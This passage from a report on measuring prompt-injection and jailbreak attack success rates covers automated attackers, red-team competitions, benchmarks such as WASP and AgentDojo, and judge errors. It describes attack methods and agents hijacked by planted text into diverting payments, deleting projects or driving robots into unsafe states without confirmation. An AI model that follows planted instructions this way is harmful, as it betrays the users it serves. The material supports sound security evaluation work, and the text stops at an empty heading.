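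A small defence had equally uneven effects. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's prompt telling it to trust the main body of its input over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, with Opus attacking, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. The attacker's wins fell from 13 of 45 to none in the peer-review scenario, and from 10 of 45 to none in a scenario where a game merchant receives false orders from the game's master. They stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. The added paragraph applies to a forged order because the order contradicts what the defender read earlier, but an attacker can coax out a password without contradicting anything.

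The defenders in these battles have no tools, so the battles test only what a model writes. The number of wins also depends on how success is checked. Jain and colleagues count 108 wins in the 945 battles under their main rules and 152 under a broader rule that searches the whole output for protected values.

### How skilled the attacker is

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied and measured the attacker's skill in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They trained 22 open models not to refuse harmful work, so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of skill. These attackers used four jailbreak methods, including TAP, on a range of target models. The study tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each request. Panfilov and colleagues measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam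 in many academic subjects.

More capable models were better attackers, with average ASR rising almost linearly with exam score (rank correlation above 0.84). For any one target, success depended on the gap between the attacker's capability and the target's. Panfilov and colleagues applied logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) to both the ASRs and the exam scores, fitted a straight line for each target, and converted the predictions back into percentages, which produced an S-shaped curve. An attacker does well while it matches or exceeds the target's capability, and its success drops quickly once the target is ahead.

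If this holds, a measured ASR can go out of date even if the defended system doesn't change, because stronger attacking models become available. Panfilov and colleagues used the same curve to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as targets improve. To place people on the curve, they assumed a human score of 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, which is a crude measure of skill at deception. However, they found that scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and engineering. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their capability suggested, so a developer's safety training can outweigh the general trend.

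For indirect prompt injection, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compares GCG with TAP on 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. On Qwen3-4B, the best attack success rate was 24.1% for GCG and 45.2% for TAP, even though GCG had the model's weights and TAP saw only responses. A single GCG run took about 1.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 0.6 hours for TAP. GCG did at least as well with random choices in place of its gradient, so it couldn't make good use of the weights, at least at this budget.

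The choice of model to write the attacks mattered more. The researchers ran TAP with GPT-5 as the attacker and again with the smaller GPT-5-mini. When the search had to produce one general-purpose text that would work across many tasks, the ASR on Qwen3-4B was 45.2% with GPT-5 and 10.7% with GPT-5-mini. The gap was much narrower for texts tailored to a single task (44.6% and 36.6%). Against GPT-5, the general-purpose attack succeeded in 4.7% of cases when GPT-5 wrote it and 0.4% when GPT-5-mini did. A tester who used only the smaller attacker would have thought GPT-5 nearly immune. Even the 4.7% understates GPT-5's vulnerability, because in 30% of the task pairs at least one of four separate searches found a text that worked.

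Attacker models can also fail because they refuse the task. In early runs with GPT-5-mini, 37% of the searches that found no attack ended with an empty text. Sometimes the attacker wrote a planted message that warned the target not to trust it. Describing the job as a defensive security test cut the empty results to 2%, though other forms of refusal became more common. Refusals may also have affected Jain and colleagues' results, in which Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17. They name refusal as one limit on what a model can discover, but the totals don't show how much of the difference it explains.

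The search method matters even when the number of attempts is the same. *AutoDojo* (2026) gave five attack methods the same number of trial runs against the target. With no defence in place, its own method had a success rate of 52.4%, and the best of the other four had 23.1%. He and colleagues ran TAP and a genetic search on the open model GPT-OSS-20B without any added defence, using the same small attacking and judging models and about 250 attempts per case. TAP succeeded in 50.0% of cases and the genetic search in 92.5%. A benchmark should therefore report the search method, the attacking model and the feedback the attacker receives, as well as the number of attempts.

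### Competitions and the benchmarks built from them

One way to recruit skilled and varied attackers is to offer cash prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 leading models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, and saw each response in real time. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to engage in every type of forbidden behavior.

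That is about one success in 29 attempts. The published ASR is higher, at 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. The rate was 5.7% for attacks through the chat and 27.1% for indirect prompt injection. For forbidden actions, the category most like the fraudulent payment, it was 4.2% through the chat and 36.8% for indirect prompt injection.

The differences between individual models need more careful interpretation because the competition was not a controlled experiment. For example, OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have inflated its rate.

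The organizers then turned the successful attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They filtered the submissions with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and behavior, which left 4,700. They replayed these on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attack per behavior broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviors, depending on the model. With ten, the figure approached 100% for most models.

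ART is a fixed set of attacks that nobody revised for the models under test. A fixed set can evidently be very effective while it is new, if skilled people wrote it. ART's organisers plan to keep the benchmark as a private leaderboard and update it through further competitions, because developers could otherwise train on the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a set of 2,679 attacks covering 41 behaviors, assembled after a later competition. That competition's organisers published the test software but withheld most of the attack texts, and they offer to run the full test on request. Withholding the texts keeps the test useful for longer, but outsiders can't inspect most of the attacks behind a score.

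The competition's organisers found that attacks transferred well between models, which seems to conflict with the 11.8% in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Differences between the tests would explain much of this gap, since ART uses attacks that passed a quality filter and allows up to 100 per behavior, while *Adaptive Adversaries* replayed one sequence of texts at a time. The two agree about the direction of transfer. In the competition, attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. A tester who needs a fixed set of attacks can therefore make it more effective by collecting them against the most robust target available.

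The competition showed little consistent relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, whereas Panfilov and colleagues found a stronger one. This conflict is harder to settle. Panfilov and colleagues tested jailbreaks on a range of models that included very small ones, while the competition tested only leading models and focused heavily on prompt injection. Either difference could explain the weaker pattern.

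### When more attacks make worse training data

Developers also use successful attacks to train the next version of a model. Most automated searches reward only success, but *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a search for training data should look for attacks that differ substantially from one another, because copies of the same attack add little.

He and colleagues tested how the choice of attacker affects a defence trained on its attacks. They ran two reinforcement-learning attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B in one simulated environment. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% of the 560 task pairs and produced 4,282 working attacks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and produced 7,132. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies in AgentDojo with three methods that were not used in training either copy.

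PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on its attacks had an ASR of 47.5% under the most successful of the three methods, while the model trained on RL-Hammer's had 27.5%. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with simpler training in which the model copies recorded correct actions. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four combinations of model and training.

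The exception was Qwen3-4B with the simpler training, where PISmith's collection did slightly better, at 12.5% against 15.0%. Each percentage comes from only 40 cases, so the difference is a single successful attack, five against six. Only the first comparison shows a large gap, with 19 successes against 11. The results are good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

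He and colleagues suspected that many of the extra attacks were rewordings. An attacker trained for success can collect further rewards by reusing a trick that works on other tasks. RL-Hammer and PISmith have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so an attacker can satisfy them with new phrasing or irrelevant padding.

To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful text redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a dictionary of recurring strategies and measured how well it explained attacks from an unrelated source, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 as its collection of attacks grew, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the early stages. This supports the rewording explanation, although the measure relies on a language model to extract the strategies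 and grade the match.

He and colleagues then built an attacker that receives an extra reward of 1 − E for each successful text, where E is the degree to which the existing dictionary explains it. The extra reward is therefore almost 0 for a reworded old trick and nearly 1 for a new strategy. This attacker produced 8,299 texts for Qwen3-4B, the largest collection for that model, and models trained on its attacks had the lowest ASR in all four combinations. With the simpler training, the ASR on Qwen3-4B fell to 2.5%. So a large collection does no harm, provided it also covers more strategies.

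The complete PIPETTE system adds a training method that rewards the model for ignoring planted text while still finishing the user's task. On GPT-OSS-20B, it cut the genetic search's ASR from 92.5% to 10.0%. The model writing those attacks was small, with about four billion parameters. It could learn from the target's responses, but its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. A stronger attacker that had read the paper might well succeed more than 10% of the time.

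## How attack success is scored

An ASR depends on what the tester counts and how the tester decides that an attack has worked. A genetic search succeeded against PIPETTE in 10.0% of cases, with many attempts at each case. The share of single attempts that succeed is usually much smaller than the share of cases.

### Repeated attempts

ASR@k is the share of attack cases in which at least one of up to k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

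ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose each false invoice has a 1% chance of getting the bookkeeper's assistant to pay. A fraudster who sends 15 has a 14% chance of being paid at least once, and one who sends 100 has a 63% chance.

Real attacks rarely fit this formula, partly because some cases are much weaker than others. If case i has its own chance p_i, the formula applies to each of the n cases separately and the benchmark takes the average:

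ASR@k = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Two tests of 100 cases can have the same average chance of success per attempt, 1%, but different ASR@15 scores. If every case is at 1%, ASR@15 is 14.0%. If ten cases are at 10% and the other 90 can't be broken, ASR@15 is only 7.9%, and more attempts can't raise the score above 10%. Further successes in a case the attacker has already broken don't add to the score.

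Learning between attempts pushes the curve up, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. Jain and colleagues measured a rise against Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% after one round to 7.9% after 15, but this could have happened without learning. Independent attempts with a 0.55% chance of success each would also reach 7.9%, and a chance that small could well show up as zero in the first round. Their separate test is better evidence of learning, because only the attackers that could see earlier exchanges won any battles.

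Developers now publish scores for several values of k. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes and several model developers. The benchmark builds on the competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe but has 28 new scenarios. Participants looked for planted texts that would make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as destroying data or sending money. After removing duplicates, the builders kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models, an average of about 40 per scenario.

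An attacker succeeds against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. If attempts were independent, the rate after 15 would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The attacks are a fixed set, so nobody learns between attempts. Weakness concentrated in some of the cases would produce this lower rate.

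The gap is wider for models that are easier to attack. The table also includes two other models from the same card, and Claude Opus 4.5's results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | ASR if attempts were independent | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
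| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

Successful attacks can all be concentrated in one scenario, as another test in Anthropic's card shows. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Against Opus 5 with reasoning on and no added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800, all in the same scenario. If attempts had succeeded at that rate in every scenario, about nine of the 14 would have been broken at least once.

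### The choice of denominator

Suppose the firm's developers test the bookkeeper's assistant by pairing each of five everyday tasks with each of four attacker goals, which makes 20 cases. They try each case ten times, and 12 of the 200 attempts succeed. Nine successes are in a single case, where the attacker diverts a payment. One is in another case with the same goal, and two are in a case where the attacker obtains the customer list. The attacks that aim to delete files or change the calendar all fail.

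| Denominator | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Cases | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Attacker goals | 2 of 4 | 50% |

All three rates are correct. The name "attack success rate" (ASR) suggests the first, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that ASRs in jailbreak research generally give the share of goals that the attacker reached. Papers differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal, and many don't state the number clearly.

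When every case gets k attempts, the share of attempts that succeed estimates ASR@1, and the share of cases broken at least once is ASR@k. The two rates are useful for different kinds of attacker. Someone who plants text on a public web page may reach thousands of agents once each. At an ASR@1 of 0.2%, a page that 10,000 agents read would hijack about 20 of them. For a fraudster who keeps sending invoices to one chosen firm, ASR@k is closer to the risk, provided k is a number of invoices the firm would tolerate.

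Counting successes per attempt or per environment can also change how two models compare. Anthropic tested its models as browser agents in 129 simulated environments, with ten attempts in each. With reasoning on and no added safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 looks four times as vulnerable by that measure. But the number of environments where at least one attempt succeeded was similar, at 11 for Opus 5 and nine for Sonnet 5. Attacks that worked once on Opus 5 tended to work again, averaging more than four successes in each of those environments, compared with little more than one for Sonnet 5.

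### What zero successes allow

A test in which no attack succeeds leaves room for a true rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the n cases are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments with the company's strongest safeguards on. This puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 2.3% (3/129). The calculation uses environments rather than the 1,290 attempts because the ten attempts in each environment are not independent. Using attempts would lower the bound to 0.23% (3/1,290). Even 129 may be too high a count if many of the environments test the same weakness.

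The bound on how often attacks succeed applies only to further cases from the same source, meaning the same kinds of environment and the same attackers using the same methods. It doesn't cover an attacker with a new method, however large n is. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which all 72 scenarios, run ten times each, gave a rate of 0.00%. For 72 independent cases, that result would give an upper bound of 4.2%. Heaton reports that an outside researcher then used his own attack and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

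Very low attack success scores on older tests are becoming common. OpenAI says in *GPT-Red* (2026) that it trained a stronger automated attacker partly because its latest models saturate commonly used tests.

### How a test decides that an attack worked

The most reliable check is ordinary code that tests what changed in the simulated environment, as in AgentDojo and Anthropic's browser test. The tester still has to write the right rule, because a check for a payment of the full balance will miss an attacker who took half of it. These checks also need an action to inspect, so they can't be used to judge whether a written answer gives a user forbidden help.

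The simplest check for written answers is a string match, which searches for set phrases or for a secret value that the model should have protected. Many early jailbreak tests searched for phrases typical of a refusal and counted any answer without one as a success. This rule counts nonsense as a success and an answer that apologises and then complies as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a comparison by Lingrui Mei and colleagues, in which one jailbreak had an ASR of 0% on every model under a string match, but up to 43% under a different judge, even on GPT models. Testers also choose how broadly to search for a secret, and a broader search can find more successes, as it did for Jain and colleagues.

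A language model can act as judge instead, reading the request and the answer and deciding whether the attack worked. Such a judge makes two kinds of error. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the test will report, on average, is:

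E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable systems appear different. In their example, half the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge labels 80% of the answers from each correctly. But the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different errors on each system. On the first, it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures as successes. On the second, it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a comparison is fair.

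False positives inflate the measured ASR most when attacks seldom succeed. Suppose the true rate is 0.2%, as on the IPI benchmark, and a judge flags every success but also 1% of the failures. The measured ASR will be about 1.2%, six times the true rate, and five out of six reported successes will be false positives.

The measured errors are often much larger than 1%. In 2024 tests by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing their order, so at least one judge ranked them wrongly. Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed that their judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance, an error they rarely saw with other models.

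The judge's errors can also depend on the attack. Some jailbreaks add gibberish to the request, which may lead the model to give confused answers that a judge misclassifies as harmful. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues filtered out responses that contained only a special marker token, because their judge had counted them as successes.

Those examples involve models from 2023 and 2024, but newer judges can be just as unreliable. The grader in the 2026 comparison of GCG and TAP was wrong about nearly half of the successes it reported on Qwen3-4B.

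A tester who knows the two error rates can correct for them by turning the formula round:

α = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

In the example above, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for the first system and the same for the second. The error rates have to come from answers that people have checked, separately for each system and, where it matters, for each kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely do this.

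### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, what range of goals the attacker might have, and under what conditions the attacker works. Two ASRs can support a claim that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, only if they estimate quantities that are worth comparing and do so accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail the first requirement, however many patients it had.

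They find the same mistake in a well-known 2023 jailbreak paper. Huang and colleagues compared GCG, the gradient search, with their own method, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they reported an ASR of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG. But their method drew 392 responses per request (eight from each of 49 settings) and picked the most promising one, while GCG drew a single response at the end of its search. If each response has even a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 will include at least one harmful one 98% of the time.

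To find out how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment and drew 49 responses from every setting. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed at about 20% in nearly all of them, but ASR@49 rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and a slight chance per attempt becomes substantial over 49 attempts. This is the reverse of the concentration effect, because the average chance stays the same while the weakness spreads over more requests.

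Plain repetition can do nearly as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 model and sampled 50 responses to each with randomness set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Junjie Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about 50 attempts each, and the best method reached 88%. The two tests used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Anyone who claims a new jailbreak based on ASR@k should at least show that it beats sending the unaltered request k times.

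Some of the requests used to test attacks may not belong in the test. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often, over 80% of the time, on requests about political activities, which OpenAI's rules restrict. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The test counts answers to the harmless requests as successful attacks, even though a model should answer them.

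In its card, Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 on the IPI benchmark, which is reasonable because both models faced the same attacks without added safeguards. Anthropic also gives 15-attempt attack success rates for rivals, including 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. It tested those models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would lower the rivals' rates, so they don't explain Anthropic's lead. Anthropic rules out a direct comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro because participants in the competition had practised on that model.

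There is a similar doubt about Anthropic's coding test. With reasoning on and no added safeguards, 7.03% of Shade's attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. But Anthropic trained this attacker on an earlier group of models, then tested it on the latest ones. If that group included Opus 4.8, some of the improvement may be because the attacker had trained against Opus 4.8 and not Opus 5.

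Small samples also limit the comparison. In the coding test, the attacker broke 13 of 40 scenarios for Opus 5 and 7 of 40 for Sonnet 5. The 95% confidence intervals are about 20% to 48% and 9% to 32%, respectively, so the test can't establish which model is safer. Each figure is based on 8,000 attempts, but they all fall within the same 40 scenarios, so the figures are less precise than they look.

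Comparing one developer's card with another's is harder still. VentureBeat listed what four companies had published by Opus 4.8's release in May 2026. Anthropic gave ASRs for four kinds of agent work, some of them at several attempt counts. OpenAI gave one score for known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services. Meta used AgentDojo, and Google published no injection test. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The implied failure rate of 2.87% can't be reliably compared with Opus 5's 0.2% or 2.0% unless the attacks, attempts and success checks are known to be alike.

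A common test run by an outsider removes some of these problems. Gray Swan now publishes its own tracker, while most public data comes from developers testing their own models, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. For indirect prompt injection, the tracker reports the chance that at least one of 15 attacks compromises the model. The results range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and keeps control of the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, though it also develops safety tests jointly with Nvidia. A 92-point gap on one test is far too wide to be explained by the choice of judge or the sample size. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon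 scored 2.5%, and the 0.2-point difference between it and Argon is a poor reason to prefer either.

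## How attacker benchmarks differ from ordinary performance benchmarks

An ordinary performance benchmark gives a system a set of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs, and reports the share it gets right. An attack success rate (ASR) is also a share, but it differs because an attacker gains when the system fails and will look for the cases where it does.

### Average case and worst case

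If the bookkeeper's assistant correctly files 98% of a sample of the firm's old invoices, the firm can expect about two mistakes per hundred on future ones. This estimate holds because suppliers don't design their invoices to confuse the assistant. A fraudster who finds out which layouts it misreads will send only those, so the 98% doesn't predict how often it will misfile the fraudster's invoices.

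An attacker may also be able to choose which system to use. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) gave 26 models 500 requests for help with weapons, terrorism and crime, and graded the harm in the answers from 0 to 100. The average model scored 42.35 and the worst, DeepSeek-R1, scored 78.05. An attacker who used all 26 models and kept the most harmful answer to each request would score 89.0. Adding another model can't lower that last figure, however safe the model is, because the attacker can ignore it.

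An attacker may be able to find a weak spot quickly by practising on unrelated tasks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* uses results from some AgentDojo suites to predict, with 76.9% accuracy, whether planted text in another suite will work better in a tool's description or its output.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack, if scored correctly, proves that an attacker can break the system under the stated conditions, but a failed attack may mean that the system is secure, the attacker was weak, or the test was flawed.

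In one task from *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of agents that use websites, the agent must post a fixed comment on a software issue. The attack is planted in the issue's description, which the agent doesn't need to read, so an agent that passes may have skipped the description. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces this task with one in which the right comment depends on what the description contains.

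Runs can also end too early. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, reports an ASR of only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but warns readers not to treat the figure as robustness because a spending cap cut that model's runs short. On an ordinary benchmark, the same fault would have lowered the model's score, and somebody would probably have reported it.

### Repeated attempts and longer conversations

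Coding benchmarks often let a model write several programs for each problem and count the problem as solved if any of them works. This is reasonable when a programmer can test all the programs and keep one that works. ASR@k likewise counts an attack as successful if any of k attempts works, but here the attacker benefits from the success, so allowing more attempts makes the system look worse instead of better.

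A persistent attacker usually changes approach after a refusal. *Proprietary Problems*, by Conley and Chang (2026) of the network and security company Cisco, compared single-message attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 closed models from five developers. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, which used strategies such as role-play, gradual escalation and splitting a request into parts. The attacker is the user, so the attacks are mostly jailbreaks.

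The single-turn ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and the multi-turn ASR from 7.89% to 88.30%. The order of the models also changed.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
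| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning are almost level on single prompts, but over several turns Nova has the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok has the highest. A buyer who saw only the single-turn scores would have no reason to prefer either model.

The gap between the two columns does not isolate the effect of extra turns. An attacker with several turns can always stop after the first, so extra turns alone should not make the attacker less successful. Yet all three of Amazon's Nova models had much lower multi-turn than single-turn rates. This is probably because the two sets of attacks differ in goals and wording as well as length, which could also account for some of the increases in other models. The comparison of Grok's two settings is better controlled, because the model and the attacks stayed the same. Turning reasoning on roughly halved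 its multi-turn ASR.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would have. They took the prompts from a bank that Cisco had curated partly for attacks with high success rates, so the percentages don't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice. They also took the success labels from the existing data without rechecking them.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement recommends runtime guardrails and says the findings inform capabilities like those in its product, Cisco AI Defense. The study offers decent evidence that a low single-turn score does not reliably predict the results of longer attacks. It does not test any guardrails, so it can't show that they would help.

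### Attack sets that age

Developers can train against public attacks, so an old attack's success rate may fall even if a new attack would work as well as the old one once did. Ordinary benchmarks also become less informative when their answers leak into training data, but developers have good reason to train on known attacks, since criminals may use them.

Training a model against attacks may do little to protect it when the same attacks are presented differently. *TRACER* (2026) examines six snapshots of models trained against attacks presented as follow-up messages. When the same attack texts were presented as retrieved documents instead, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 18% to 53%. A developer who kept testing with follow-up messages would have seen only the lower rate and missed most of the problem.

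*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ageing on a larger scale. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, report that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks that people had found in Gray Swan's public competition had nearly stopped working too, with success rates below 1% against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers built a stronger attacker to test whether prompt injection was nearly solved, as these results might suggest.

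Kurakin and colleagues' attacker is a group of AI agents that search in parallel. They work in teams, each with a suggested strategy, and share notes and their best attempts. The test has 100 scenarios. In each, the attacker tries to make the target agent call a tool in a way that is unrelated to its task and usually harmless. For example, an agent that is booking a tutoring session might be led to record somebody's health readings. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals so that a model couldn't pass by recognising that an action was dangerous. An attack counts only if the target agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments.

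The attacker succeeded even against models that had looked robust in the public competition, and it did better when a more capable model ran it. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash resisted it poorly despite high scores on ordinary benchmarks. This is strong evidence that the competition scores were low partly because the attacks were old. It's weaker evidence about theft, because a model that would record an unwanted health reading might still refuse to empty a bank account. The researchers had also switched off the Gemini models' external defences, and their attacker received a graded score after each attempt.

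An old attack set can still reveal a weak system, as AgentDojo did when Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. But when a score on the same public set falls from one release to the next, the tester needs new attacks to find out whether the system improved. New attacks can be hard to get because researchers often withhold their attacking programs for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one reproducible open-source program that adapts its attacks, and it rarely succeeded even against older models.

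### When low ability looks like security

An incompetent system scores badly on an ordinary benchmark but may score well on an attack benchmark. The attacker relies on the hijacked agent to carry out the attack, and an incompetent agent may fail to do so.

WASP measures separately whether an attack diverts the agent from its task and whether the agent completes the attacker's goal. It uses working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and of the forum Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can plant text in an issue or a comment but can't change the page around it. There are 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or changing the victim's email address. Evtimov and colleagues combined each goal with two user tasks and two ways of writing the planted text, for 84 cases. A language model judged whether the text had diverted the agent, and fixed rules checked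 whether the attacker's goal was complete.

The attack diverted agents in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the agent, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. The table shows four of the agents, all with some defence in the model or its instructions.

| Agent | Diverted by the attack | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
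| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |

The attacker's success rate was zero against both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o mostly ignored the planted text and did what the user wanted. GPT-4o-mini abandoned the user's task in more than half the cases but then failed to complete the attacker's. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". They followed one GPT-4o agent action by action and found that it often got confused halfway or returned to the user's request.

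The two steps can be written as a product. Let h be the share of cases in which the attack diverts the agent, and c the share of those in which the agent then completes the attacker's goal:

ASR = h × c

For o1, h is 85.7% and c is about 19%. If a later agent were just as easy to divert but could complete 90% of the attacks that diverted it, the ASR would be 77%. To keep the ASR at o1's 16.7%, the developer would have to cut h to about 19%. More capable agents therefore need to resist diversion better just to keep the same ASR.

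Newer tests suggest that both factors have been changing. In *ToolHazard* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest success rate on legitimate tasks and was also the most vulnerable to attack. The small model Qwen3-4B was less affected, which *ToolHazard* attributes to its weakness at following instructions. But GPT-5 had a lower ASR than GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower ASR than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so developers had reduced h enough to offset the gain in ability. The margin was small, and four types of attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time against GPT-5.

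Some recent agents are competent enough to carry out an attacker's instructions. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control robots, in five combinations of model and reasoning effort. Planted instructions led to an unsafe state in 81.82% to 90.91% of episodes, and no agent refused a task or asked for confirmation. These percentages look like 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the sample is probably too small to rank the models. The paper concludes that a more capable agent is more likely to complete a harmful task.

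Researchers can avoid crediting an agent for being too incompetent to finish the attacker's task by counting an attack as successful once it diverts the agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does this with WASP. This stricter rule makes the score depend more on a judge, since no fixed rule can easily tell whether an agent has been diverted.

### Whether capability predicts robustness

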